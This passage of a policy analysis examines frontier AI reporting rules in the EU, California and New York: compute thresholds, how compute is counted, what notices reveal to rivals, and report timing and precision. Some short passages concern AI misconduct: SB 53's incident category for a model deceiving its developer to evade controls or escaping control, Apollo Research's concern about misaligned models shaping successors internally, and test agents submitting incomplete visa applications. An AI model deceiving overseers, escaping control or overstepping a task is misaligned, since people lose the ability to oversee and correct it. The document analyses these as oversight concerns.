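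According to the National Law Review guide, New York's law exempts qualifying academic research by accredited New York colleges and universities. Large developers must renew their registration every two years, or sooner if a model's ownership or the information they reported changes materially.

### Designation and rebuttal in the EU

Classifying models by compute can produce errors in either direction, and the AI Act has a procedure for each. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain both procedures. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

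The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as carrying systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, starting with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, and training compute (Mishcon de Reya, *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*). A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. If a provider fails to notify the Commission when required, the Commission can still designate the model and can fine the provider.

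A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue, when it notifies the European Commission, that the model exceptionally carries no systemic risk, but it must prove this. Its best argument is that the model falls short of the most advanced ones. It can't argue that its safeguards remove the risk, because the Commission treats safeguards as part of managing a risk that still exists. The heavier duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end when it tells the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially.

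A provider discloses much more in a rebuttal than in a notification. To notify, it reports its compute estimate and explains how it made it. To rebut the presumption, it should also supply actual or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission strongly advises adding the model's architecture, number of parameters and training techniques. These details would be valuable to competitors, so providers depend on the Commission to meet its duty to keep them confidential. A successful rebuttal also amounts to an official finding that the model is less capable than the most advanced models, which may put off customers and investors.

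The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Commission expects this level to rise over time. A developer's legal status therefore depends partly on how capable its rivals' models are, and a provider preparing a rebuttal has to estimate how its own model compares with them.

### How developers count compute

An annex to the guidelines describes two ways to estimate training compute. In the hardware method, a developer multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed the run achieved. One of the European Commission's examples is a language model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, which has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, the training run uses about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. A company running 100,000 of these chips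 at half their peak speed would pass the European threshold in a little over two days and the American threshold in a little over three weeks.

The other method starts from the model's design. For many large language models, training compute is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters would reach 10^25 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens.

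Either method is acceptable if the provider believes its estimate is accurate to within 30 percent. A provider with an honest estimate of 8 × 10^24 could therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold.

The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Developers must count the compute used to generate private synthetic data (training material that an AI model produced), including samples they threw away. They can leave out compute used for safety tests, failed experiments and generating synthetic data that anyone can obtain. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, objected to counting synthetic data because the final training mix is unlikely to include an entire generated data set.

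Compute for reinforcement learning is difficult to count because a model makes many attempts at a task and a grader scores them before the developer adjusts any parameters. Making the attempts can take more compute than adjusting the parameters, and the compute for the attempts should probably count under the Commission's general rule. But developers can leave out the compute used to train a reward model, which often does the grading, and the annex leaves open whether running the grader counts. SB 53 includes compute for reinforcement learning but doesn't break it down.

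Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, raises a bigger problem because the small model can inherit much of the larger one's ability. Under the EU annex, the developer counts the compute used to generate private outputs but not the compute used to train the larger model. If the larger model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train and the smaller one took 4 × 10^24, including the compute used to generate the outputs it learned from, the smaller model stays well below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

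Elsewhere in the guidelines, however, the Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, concludes that a smaller variant still counts as general-purpose if the larger model it came from did. If the same reasoning applies to systemic risk, the provider can't avoid its duties by releasing only the smaller version. The two passages are hard to reconcile, and the Commission should say which one applies.

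### Staying just below a threshold

Under these counting rules, developers can stay below a threshold in several ways, such as distilling a model or publishing its synthetic data so that the compute used to generate it no longer counts. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether a developer distilled a model to avoid the law, because distillation also makes a model cheaper to run.

Training can also be divided between companies. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, another company could therefore use almost 10^25 FLOP on further training without taking on a provider's duties. A company that trained a new model with just over 10^25 FLOP would have to notify the Commission.

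California's wording has a similar gap. Its definition of a frontier model counts compute from both the original training run and later modifications, but a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations. If one company trained a model with 0.7 × 10^26 operations and another added 0.5 × 10^26, the result might be a frontier model even though neither company is a frontier developer. A court could read the definitions differently, but drafters can avoid the problem by stating whose compute counts.

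### Compute and capability have come apart

Compute was a reasonable proxy for capability when developers improved their models mostly by training larger ones on more data. Since then, they have made large gains through reinforcement learning and by letting models reason for longer when answering. The compute a model uses to answer a question doesn't count towards a training threshold.

OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less compute than GPT-4.5, released that February, but GPT-5 was the more capable model overall. A compute threshold set between the two would have triggered a report for the weaker model but not the stronger one. A rival relying on compute notices would have concluded that OpenAI was losing ground.

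Because compute tracks capability imperfectly, it is a worse guide for regulators but reveals less to competitors. Suppose that half of all developers have passed some capability level, half have passed some compute line, and the two tests agree for three developers in four. Learning that a developer has passed the compute line then raises the chance that it has passed the capability level from 50 to 75 percent.

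### What one bit can reveal

A pure threshold notification answers one yes-or-no question about a developer. If the probability of a yes is p, the answer provides on average −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits of information, where one bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. The average is zero when everyone already knows the answer.

Suppose a competitor knows only that a developer's largest run used between 10^24 and 10^28 operations, with every order of magnitude equally likely. Learning whether the run exceeded 10^26 gives the competitor one bit of information, because the two answers are equally likely. Learning whether it exceeded 10^25 gives about 0.8 bits, because the competitor could already put the chance at 75%. Learning that it exceeded 10^24 gives no information, because the competitor already knew that.

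Learning that the 10^25 FLOP threshold was crossed provides only about 0.4 bits of information, while learning that it was not crossed provides 2 bits because that outcome is less expected. If the law makes every crossing public, the absence of a report implies that the threshold was not crossed, and so may reveal more than a report would.

How much the news matters in a race also depends on the competitor's capability. Take two developers whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. Before any news, the expected gap between them is 2/3. If both then learn who has passed 1, the expected gap falls to 1/3 when both or neither have passed it, and rises to 1 when only one has.

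Whether the two developers are on the same side of the line is one bit of information, so it can have either of the effects that race models describe. It can alarm a developer whose rival is close or calm one whose rival is distant.

A drafter can move the threshold to change how often each kind of news arrives. The table shows the chance of each outcome and, in brackets, the expected gap once both developers know the outcome.

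| Threshold | Both have passed | Only one has passed | Neither has passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 81% (0.60) | 18% (1.00) | 1% (0.07) |
| 1 | 25% (0.33) | 50% (1.00) | 25% (0.33) |
| 1.8 | 1% (0.07) | 18% (1.00) | 81% (0.60) |

With a threshold of 0.2, developers usually learn that both have passed it, which hardly changes the expected gap between them. A threshold of 1.8 is also usually uninformative, but if both developers pass it, they learn that they are almost level at the very front, which is the most dangerous thing they could learn in a highly decisive race.

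Real developers also know their own position. Before learning anything about its rival, a developer at 1.9 expects a gap of about 0.9. The expected gap falls to about 0.4 if it learns that the rival has passed 1, and rises to 1.4 if it learns that the rival hasn't. For a developer at 0.1, the effects are reversed.

These examples only illustrate what a notice can reveal. They are not equilibrium results, because they omit how developers would change their safety levels in response and whether they would change their training plans to control what a notice reveals. Real competitors also have other sources of information, such as chip purchases and hiring, so they usually learn less from a notice than in these examples.

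### Saturation and updating

Passing a fixed threshold becomes less newsworthy as more developers do it. When President Biden signed the executive order in October 2023, no model tracked by Epoch AI, a research institute, had passed 10^26 operations. The first to do so was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Extrapolating the trend, Epoch projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Epoch counts only notable models, so the actual totals could be higher.

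By mid-2025, Epoch AI had already identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast on the website of the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028. All these numbers are based on estimates. When a developer publishes no details, Epoch infers the training compute from benchmark performance, which becomes less reliable as the link between compute and capability weakens.

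If 19 in 20 developers have passed a compute threshold, learning whether a particular one has passed it reveals only about 0.3 bits of information. The threshold therefore becomes safer to publish as more developers pass it. But it also places more companies under duties that legislators intended for a few, and a regulator can no longer use it to tell which models deserve attention.

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision.

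An internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026 but postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April the Commission still hadn't committed to changing the threshold, although observers expected tens of models to pass it within months, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The threshold was still 10^25 in the text of 27 July.

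In California, the Legislature decides whether to update the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer. Under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change them, starting with a report due by 1 January 2027. The department has to consider whether developers could tell in advance that a definition covers them and whether outsiders could check. According to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), an earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a foundation model, the broader category to which frontier models belong.

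When a threshold is raised to near the frontier again, rivals can learn from public notices which developers have reached the frontier. The debate about regulatory burden leaves out this drawback. Drafters who want a threshold to keep up with the technology therefore have more reason to make notifications confidential. They could also keep the old threshold for public duties and add a higher one that requires notifying only the regulator.

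### Triggers based on capability

SB 53 lets developers set their own capability thresholds. A large developer must explain in its framework how it defines and assesses thresholds for "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

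Passing one of these thresholds does not by itself trigger a report, but the result would appear in the risk summary that accompanies a release or in the confidential summaries of internal use. Developers also decide, in the same framework, when they have modified a model enough to need a new release report. The closest thing to a legal capability trigger is one of the four kinds of critical safety incident. If a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, the developer must report it even if nobody was harmed.

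A rival learns more from a report triggered by a model's capabilities. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework set a "High" level for AI self-improvement, at which a model would help OpenAI's researchers about as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. News that a model had reached that level would reveal how strong it was and suggest that OpenAI's next model would arrive sooner.

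Capability is also a harder trigger to administer. An outsider can compare a compute figure with the company's chips and electricity use, but a developer that tests lightly may never find out that it has passed a capability threshold. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. Each company also writes its own capability levels, so a regulator can't easily compare them, and rivals may not know how one company's "High" compares with another's.

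Still, regulators need capability information more than compute figures, because a model's danger comes from its capabilities. The best arrangement is probably to use compute to decide which companies must report, and to have those companies tell the regulator confidentially when a model reaches a capability threshold.

This arrangement has a weakness if developers agree to limit the pace of development. A firm could break the agreement by improving its training methods without ever crossing a new compute threshold, and its rivals would not find out unless the regulator or an evaluator told them something about its capabilities.

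## Choosing when a report is due

A law can require a developer to report on a model before training, during internal use, at release, or after an incident. Most deadlines in frontier AI laws fall at release or after an incident. By then, rivals can often test the model themselves, so the timing of a report matters most to a race between developers when the report is due before release.

| Stage | Rule | When the report is due | Who receives it |
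|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and training | US Commerce Department proposal of 2024 (never final) | Every quarter, covering plans for the next six months | The department, in confidence |
| Planning and training | EU AI Act | Within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold or learning that the model will meet it | European Commission |
| Internal use | California SB 53 | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
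| Internal use | New York RAISE Act | Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, or on another agreed schedule | Department of Financial Services |
| Release | California and New York | On or before the day of release | The public |
| Release | EU Code of Practice | By the day of release, though the full report can follow up to 15 business days later | The Commission's AI Office |
| Incident | California | Within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
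| Incident | New York | Within 72 hours | Department of Financial Services |
| Incident with imminent danger to life or limb | California and New York | Within 24 hours | Police or another suitable authority |
| Incident | EU Code of Practice | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office |
| Incident | US House bill H.R. 9477 (not law) | Within 7 days | Commerce Department |

### Planning and training

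The most forward-looking of these rules never took effect. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed it in September 2024 to carry out Executive Order 14110. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), published in the Federal Register, would have required a company to email the bureau every quarter if it was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations, acquiring a very large computing cluster, or planning to do either within six months. Notices would have been due on the 15th of January, April, July and October. The April notice, for example, would have had to cover any such activity planned up to 15 October.

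The notice could be short. The bureau would reply with questions on the subjects listed in the order, including red-team tests, in which testers attack the model to find flaws. The company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an answer the bureau found incomplete, and seven days to clarify an answer.

How early the bureau learned of a run would have depended on when the company decided to start it relative to the notice deadlines. Suppose a company decided on 16 April to start a large run on 1 June. Its next notice would be due on 15 July, six weeks after the run began, and its detailed answers would probably arrive in mid-August. If it had decided two days earlier, the bureau would have known by 15 April. Few companies plan a run of this size only six weeks ahead, though, so with the six-month window the bureau would probably have learned of most runs before they started.

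A company that had reported once also had to file in each of the next seven quarters, even if only to confirm that it had nothing to report. This let the bureau tell whether a company had stopped training large models or had just stopped reporting.

The bureau wanted to know about future plans partly because, it argued, the government needed to know how many companies were developing such models so that it could step in if the defence industry was likely to lack them. A rule concerned only with dangerous models might not need to cover plans so far ahead.

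News of a company's planned run is among the most valuable lead information that any of these rules would collect. The bureau called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it. The Defense Production Act, the law behind the proposal, forbids publishing it unless the President decides that secrecy would harm national defence. The paperwork would have been light. The bureau expected at most 15 companies to qualify and estimated 5,000 hours of work a year in total, or about 330 hours each for 15 companies.

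In *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, Chaudhry (2024) asked the bureau on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, to expand the quarterly reports so that they described red-team results and safety practices more accurately. He also proposed a confidential channel for employees. The bureau had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The EU's two-week deadline for notice runs from an event rather than a fixed date. In its guidelines, the Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before the main training run starts. Providers have to reserve chips in advance, so they will usually know by then that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP. The notice can therefore arrive before training begins.

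An event-based deadline reveals more about timing than a fixed one. If a rival saw a notice filed on 15 July under the American proposal, it would learn that a run was under way or would start by January. An EU notice would show that the provider had made its estimate within the previous two weeks.

The AI Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets, but sets no date for adding a model. If the Commission listed each model as soon as it received the provider's notice, competitors could learn of a training run still in progress. The Commission could avoid this by waiting until the provider releases the model.

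### Internal use

Developers use their newest models before anyone else can. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, an essay in the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, quotes OpenAI's February 2026 announcement of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said that its team had used early versions of the model to improve the training of later ones and support their deployment. Outsiders learned this on the day of release, after the work was done.

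SB 53 would cover such use only through the periodic summaries of risk from internal use. An earlier version of the bill would have made developers publish their assessments of that risk. According to a committee analysis for the California Assembly, an amendment replaced this requirement with confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services.

A large developer's published framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to use a model "extensively internally", according to AGORA's copy of the statute. The developer therefore has to consider the risks at that point, but the state may not read the summary for another three months. A drafter who wanted earlier warning could require the developer to send the summary when it makes the decision, before extensive internal use begins.

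California and New York also differ in who controls the schedule. In California, a developer can set another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. New York's statute requires the office's agreement, according to the National Law Review guide. The law firm Davis Polk lists New York's rulemaking power among the notable differences between the two laws, so New York may be able to adjust some details without new legislation.

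Both states' reporting rules depend on the developer having assessed something. SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a developer that assesses its models less often also reports less. Even a prompt summary may be vague, since the statute does not say how detailed it must be.

In the EU, most duties begin when a provider places a model on the market. A recital in the AI Act excludes a model that its developer uses only internally, if that use is not essential to providing a product or service to others and does not affect people's rights. Recitals guide interpretation but aren't binding. It is unclear whether using a model to write much of the code for its commercial successor would count as essential. The Commission could settle this with a sentence in its guidelines.

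### Release

California and New York require a developer to publish its transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' reports as identical. Developers have little commercial reason to publish early, so in practice the deadline is the day of release.

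The EU's version is a private, more detailed report. The AI Act is general, so most of the specifics come from the Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025, which companies can sign to show that they comply. Signatories must adopt a safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model has met or will meet the threshold, and at least two weeks before release. By the day of release they must give the AI Office a model report covering the model, its risks and their safeguards. If a company acting in good faith submits an interim report on time, the AI Office can give it up to 15 extra business days. Companies must generally update the reports for their most capable models on the market at least every six months.

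None of these deadlines gives a regulator time to study a report before release. The federal vetting that President Trump ordered in June 2026 does allow time, because it can begin up to 30 days before release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) criticised the process for having no published criteria and no legal basis beyond government pressure. Thirty days' access to a finished model also reveals little about how it was used internally in the months before.

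Competitors can learn more from a release-day report when the developer releases the model in stages. De Mooy notes that in mid-2026 OpenAI gave only selected organisations access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks. If that limited access counted as deployment under SB 53, the transparency report was due at the start of the two weeks, when most rivals could not use the model. The report could then have been their best source of information about it for a while.

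### Incidents

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it but does not define discovery. New York gives them 72 hours, starting when they determine that an incident occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe that one did.

Suppose a developer finds suspicious activity on the first of the month, has good reason to believe by the 5th that it was a critical incident, and confirms this on the 20th. The New York report is due on the 8th. The California report is due on the 20th if a reasonable belief counts as discovery, or around the 5th of the next month if only confirmation does. A developer could therefore gain more time from how "discovery" is read than from the difference between 72 hours and 15 days.

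Both states set a 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The notice goes to a suitable authority, such as the police. In New York, developers must still file the 72-hour report as well, according to the news site Infobae (2026). Developers in both states can amend a report as they learn more, which makes short deadlines easier to meet.

The EU Code of Practice sets deadlines by type of harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Each deadline runs from when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement. The signatory must then send an update at least every four weeks until it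 has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

The definition of an incident can matter more than the deadline. The California Assembly analysis records an amendment that limited some categories of critical safety incident to events that actually cause harm. Under the final wording, the theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer whose weights were stolen without injury would have five days to report the theft under the EU code and no deadline in California.

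A 2026 case shows the same gap. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), drawing on the New York Times, reports that AI agents Anthropic was testing submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website between May and August. The news emerged in the autumn, months after the first application. Nobody suffered physical harm, so California's 15-day deadline probably never applied.

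Jay Clayton, who heads President Trump's task force on AI, cited the visa applications as an example of why the task force was considering mandatory incident reports. It has 120 days from 4 October to make its recommendations, so they are due around the beginning of February 2027.

### The case for reporting during development

In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and related dangers, make a detailed case for oversight before release. They argue that companies will use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else can. If an AI with goals its developers did not intend were used for AI research, it could influence the systems that came after it. They also worry that a company could speed up its research out of sight and gather power that no outside body could check.

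They point out that in other safety-critical industries, governments regulate some hazardous products before they reach customers. Among other measures, they recommend that companies share targeted information about internal use with selected recipients, including government. They argue for early notice to someone able to act on it, which does not require publication.

The 2024 proposal *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* argues that reported safety information would help developers manage risks and help policymakers design better-targeted rules.

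The most concrete American proposal comes from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 26 October 2026) reports on an ARI framework that would give the federal government a closer look at AI's role in building new models. ARI had already described such a system in August, in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026).

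The August blueprint would require developers to report every quarter on how far AI had automated their research, and to report material changes within four business days of discovering them. It would cover developers that had trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The reports would rely mainly on figures an auditor could check, such as the share of compute devoted to autonomous AI work and the share of AI outputs that a person examined. Developers would supplement these with their own estimates, such as how many hours of researchers' work the AI had done.

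ARI gives several reasons for singling out AI research. Automating it could speed up the development of every other dangerous capability so much that the government could no longer update its standards in time. People also check less of the work as more of it is automated, so a government that waits will find less human oversight to report on. ARI adds that nobody yet knows whether automated research will lead to runaway progress or stall, and that the companies holding the evidence have an incentive to keep it private.

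The most serious objection to early reporting is probably the risk of a leak. The share of a developer's research that is done autonomously is valuable early information, and foreign intelligence services would want it too. ARI proposes strict security, an exemption from freedom-of-information requests, and public summaries only on safety, evaluation and oversight. These protections would still depend on a government office being able to keep secrets.

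Early reports are also less reliable, because a company may cancel a planned run or change its size, and nobody knows exactly what a model can do until after training. Duties that depend on a company's assessments, as in California, may discourage companies from making those assessments. ARI's blueprint partly avoids this by requiring specific measurements and internal records whether or not the company has made an assessment.

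Developers may also fear that a government with early notice will intervene too readily. De Mooy cites a 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models in the summer of 2026, imposed through an export control order when the government had no published criteria. Under ARI's blueprint, an emergency stop-work order would expire after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

These objections are stronger against notices of planned training than against reports on internal use, because a planned model can't yet hurt anyone and news of it is mostly about the race between AI developers. A model already in use inside a company can do damage, and a regulator can ask what the model has done.

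### How old the information is

The AI frontier moves quickly compared with quarterly reporting. Epoch AI found that models that led its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, stayed in first place for a median of seven weeks. A report filed on the last day of a quarter describes events up to 13 weeks old.

If leaders lose first place at a constant rate, with a median lead of seven weeks, the model that led at the start of the quarter has about a 28 percent chance of still leading when such a report arrives. New York allows another 30 days for filing, so a developer's summary of a 1 January assessment could arrive on 30 April, 17 weeks later, when the January leader would have about a 19 percent chance of still leading. The index covers models that Epoch AI can test, so the order among unreleased models could change faster or slower.

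Capability figures also go out of date. According to Dawn, Anthropic said in June 2026 that the length of the tasks AI could complete on its own had been doubling roughly every four months. If a figure doubles every d months, its value after t months is 2^(t/d) times the reported one. With a doubling time of four months, a three-month-old figure is too low by a factor of 2^(3/4), or about 1.7. If a developer reported that its best model could complete eight-hour tasks, a reader three months later should expect its best model to complete tasks of about 13 hours.

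| Age of the figure | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 1.11 | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| 3 months | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 4 months | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 12 months | 16 | 8 | 4 |

Developers who don't adjust for progress since a rival's report will underestimate that rival. Suppose one developer's best model can handle eight-hour tasks and another's can handle six-hour tasks, and each developer knows its own current figure but sees the other's from three months ago. If task length doubles every four months, the weaker developer sees about 4.8 hours for the stronger one and concludes that it is ahead. The stronger developer sees about 3.6 hours for the weaker one and overestimates its lead.

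A competent rival would adjust an old figure for the trend, so delay mostly hides departures from the trend. If a rival thinks the doubling time is between three and six months, its highest estimate of a competitor's current figure will be 1.4 times its lowest when the report is three months old, and four times its lowest when the report is a year old. A sudden breakthrough inside one company would not appear until the next report.

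These calculations assume smooth growth, but a developer's abilities tend to rise in steps as it finishes new models. A three-month-old figure might still be exactly right, or it might describe the model before last. These steps are the main argument for ARI's four-day notice, because a quarterly report usually won't be due when one happens. But anyone who learned that a developer had filed such a notice could guess that it had made a large advance, even without seeing the contents.

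### What a delay can and can't do

Economists have studied whether a contest organiser should hide the standings for a time. In *Designing Dynamic Contests* (2019), Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir model competitors who must make a first breakthrough before they can finish a project, and don't know whether that breakthrough is possible. News of a rival's breakthrough encourages the others by showing that it is possible, but also discourages them by showing that they are behind.

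A contest organiser wants the competitors to keep working. Bimpikis and his co-authors show that the organiser can do better by withholding news of progress for a period and then disclosing it. The timing of the news affects the chance that someone succeeds and how long success takes.

The result doesn't directly support delaying reports about AI, because the organiser wants to stop laggards from giving up, while a government worried about safety might be relieved if a distant laggard stopped racing. Hiding a wide gap could keep that laggard in the race. Hiding a narrow gap could help if the race is highly decisive, as in the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Emery-Xu and colleagues, where close rivals cut safety the most.

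The encouragement effect is more useful to a drafter. If a company found a way for AI to do most of its research, every competitor would learn from a prompt public report that this was possible, and some would invest more in trying. Delaying the report would withhold this proof for a time. Contest organisers can control most of what competitors learn, but governments have less control because AI companies also hear from former employees, suppliers and customers.

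Delaying a report until it is less useful to rivals also makes it less useful as a warning. If a developer learned in January that its model could find serious flaws in widely used software, other companies would need to know before an attacker had a similar model. A report in April might come too late for them to repair the flaws. The government would also lose months in which it could have tested the model or asked the developer to restrict access.

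Reporting delays also weaken any agreement to slow down. Summarizing game-theory work from MIT and Columbia in *Import AI 468*, Clark (2026) names trust and transparency as the two ingredients of a successful slowdown. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, a cheating firm gains a larger lead with each additional month that its progress stays hidden from a rival. A company that expected to see its competitors' progress only a year late would find it hard to trust a promise to hold back.

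A rule can avoid part of this conflict by setting different deadlines for different readers. The regulator could receive reports on internal use within days, and other developers could receive incident warnings almost as fast, without details of the model's size and capabilities. A yes-or-no statement of whether a company is complying with a pacing agreement could go out just as quickly. Figures that show a company's position could reach the public later.

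The delay before publication could end when the developer releases the model, since rivals can then test it. The rule would also need a final deadline, such as a year after the report, because a company could otherwise use a powerful model internally and never publish anything about it. Clinical trial rules already let some sponsors delay publishing results until regulators approve a product, and researchers still argue over how long the public should wait.

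## Choosing how precise a report must be

A law can let a developer report a figure less exactly instead of delaying it. Under rules already in force, European providers can tick a size range instead of giving a number, California accepts a summary of a risk assessment instead of the assessment itself, and developers sum up a model's dangers in a level such as "High" or "Critical". These methods hide details from competitors, but also from anyone who needs to check the report, and some reveal more than they seem to.

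### Ranges in the European forms

The EU's Code of Practice includes the *Model Documentation Form*, a standard form on which providers of general-purpose models record technical details. How precise an answer must be depends on who will read it.

| Fact | EU AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | One of eight ranges | One of eight ranges |
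| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Training time | Days, and chip-days for each type of chip | One of four ranges | Nothing |
| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing |
| Energy used in training | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Nothing |
| Compute needed to run a sample task | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Nothing |

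Companies that build on a model receive their information automatically. The provider discloses the rest, including the exact figures, only when the AI Office requests it for itself or for a national authority. The AI Office may request only what the task strictly requires, and officials who receive the figures must keep them confidential. AI companies sometimes build products on a rival's model, but the only figure in the table they would receive is the parameter range.

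The ranges protect less than they appear to, because national authorities also receive some exact figures. If a provider reports that its model needs 1.4 × 10^17 operations to generate 100,000 tokens, an official can assume two operations per parameter and calculate that the model uses about 700 billion parameters for each token. That is much more precise than the form's range of 500 billion to 1 trillion. The energy figure allows a rougher estimate of training compute. A drafter who replaces a number with a range should check whether readers can calculate the number from other figures in the same report.

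The public sees much wider ranges. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what every provider of a general-purpose model must publish about its training data. For text, the provider selects less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The middle range spans four orders of magnitude. Most models near the frontier probably fall in or near the top range, so a rival learns very little from the answer.

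The Commission says it asked for specific details only where people need them to exercise their rights, such as copyright. Providers don't have to disclose the exact mix of their data. For works licensed from rightsholders, they need only confirm that they have licences and name the kinds of content. For websites they scraped themselves, they must list the top 10 percent of domain names by amount of content taken, though small companies can give a shorter list.

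Some of the written answers could help a rival more than any of the ranges. A provider must give the month in which it last collected training data, which shows roughly how recent the model is. It must also provide information about any AI model whose outputs it used as training data, including its own unreleased models. This could show a rival that the provider had a private model good enough to generate training data for the public one. The Commission included the question partly to stop providers from avoiding the other disclosures by passing data through another model first, but it could have asked for the answer in confidence.

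### What a band hides and what it gives away

In the earlier example, a rival knows only that a developer's largest training run used between 10^24 and 10^28 operations. Public bands one order of magnitude wide divide this range into four equally likely possibilities, so learning the band gives the rival 2 bits of information. Bands half an order wide create eight possibilities and give 3 bits, and each further halving adds one bit. A figure with two significant digits, which is what the AI Office receives, would give the rival about 8 bits.

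These numbers are for a single report, but a developer's training compute moves through the bands over time. If it grows fivefold a year, it crosses a band one order of magnitude wide about every 17 months, because 5^(17/12) is almost 10. On the day it enters a new band, it equals the boundary between the two, so a rival that sees the change that day learns the figure as precisely as if the developer had published it.

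The rival can then project that figure forward. Suppose a developer crosses 10^27 operations in March, and the rival believes the developer's compute is growing fourfold to sixfold a year. By the following March, the rival would expect a figure between 4 × 10^27 and 6 × 10^27, while the published band would still be 10^27 to 10^28.

Two companies can estimate the gap between them from the dates on which each crossed a compute threshold, even if neither has published its compute. If one crosses 10^27 operations in March and the other in September, the second is six months behind, or a factor of about 2.2 in compute. In the models by Armstrong and colleagues, safety depends on this gap.

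In practice, compute rises in jumps as developers start new runs. If each run is three times as large as the one before, the first run above 10^27 could be anywhere between 10^27 and 3 × 10^27. Knowing that a run crossed the threshold then gives less information about its size than it would under smooth growth, but still narrows the possibilities more than the band does.

A drafter can restore some of the lost uncertainty by publishing bands on fixed dates instead of updating them whenever a developer crosses a boundary. With fivefold growth a year, a developer that appears in a new band is at most about 1.5 times above the boundary if the list is quarterly, but could be up to five times above it if the list is yearly. A yearly list therefore hides a developer's position much better, even with bands of the same width.

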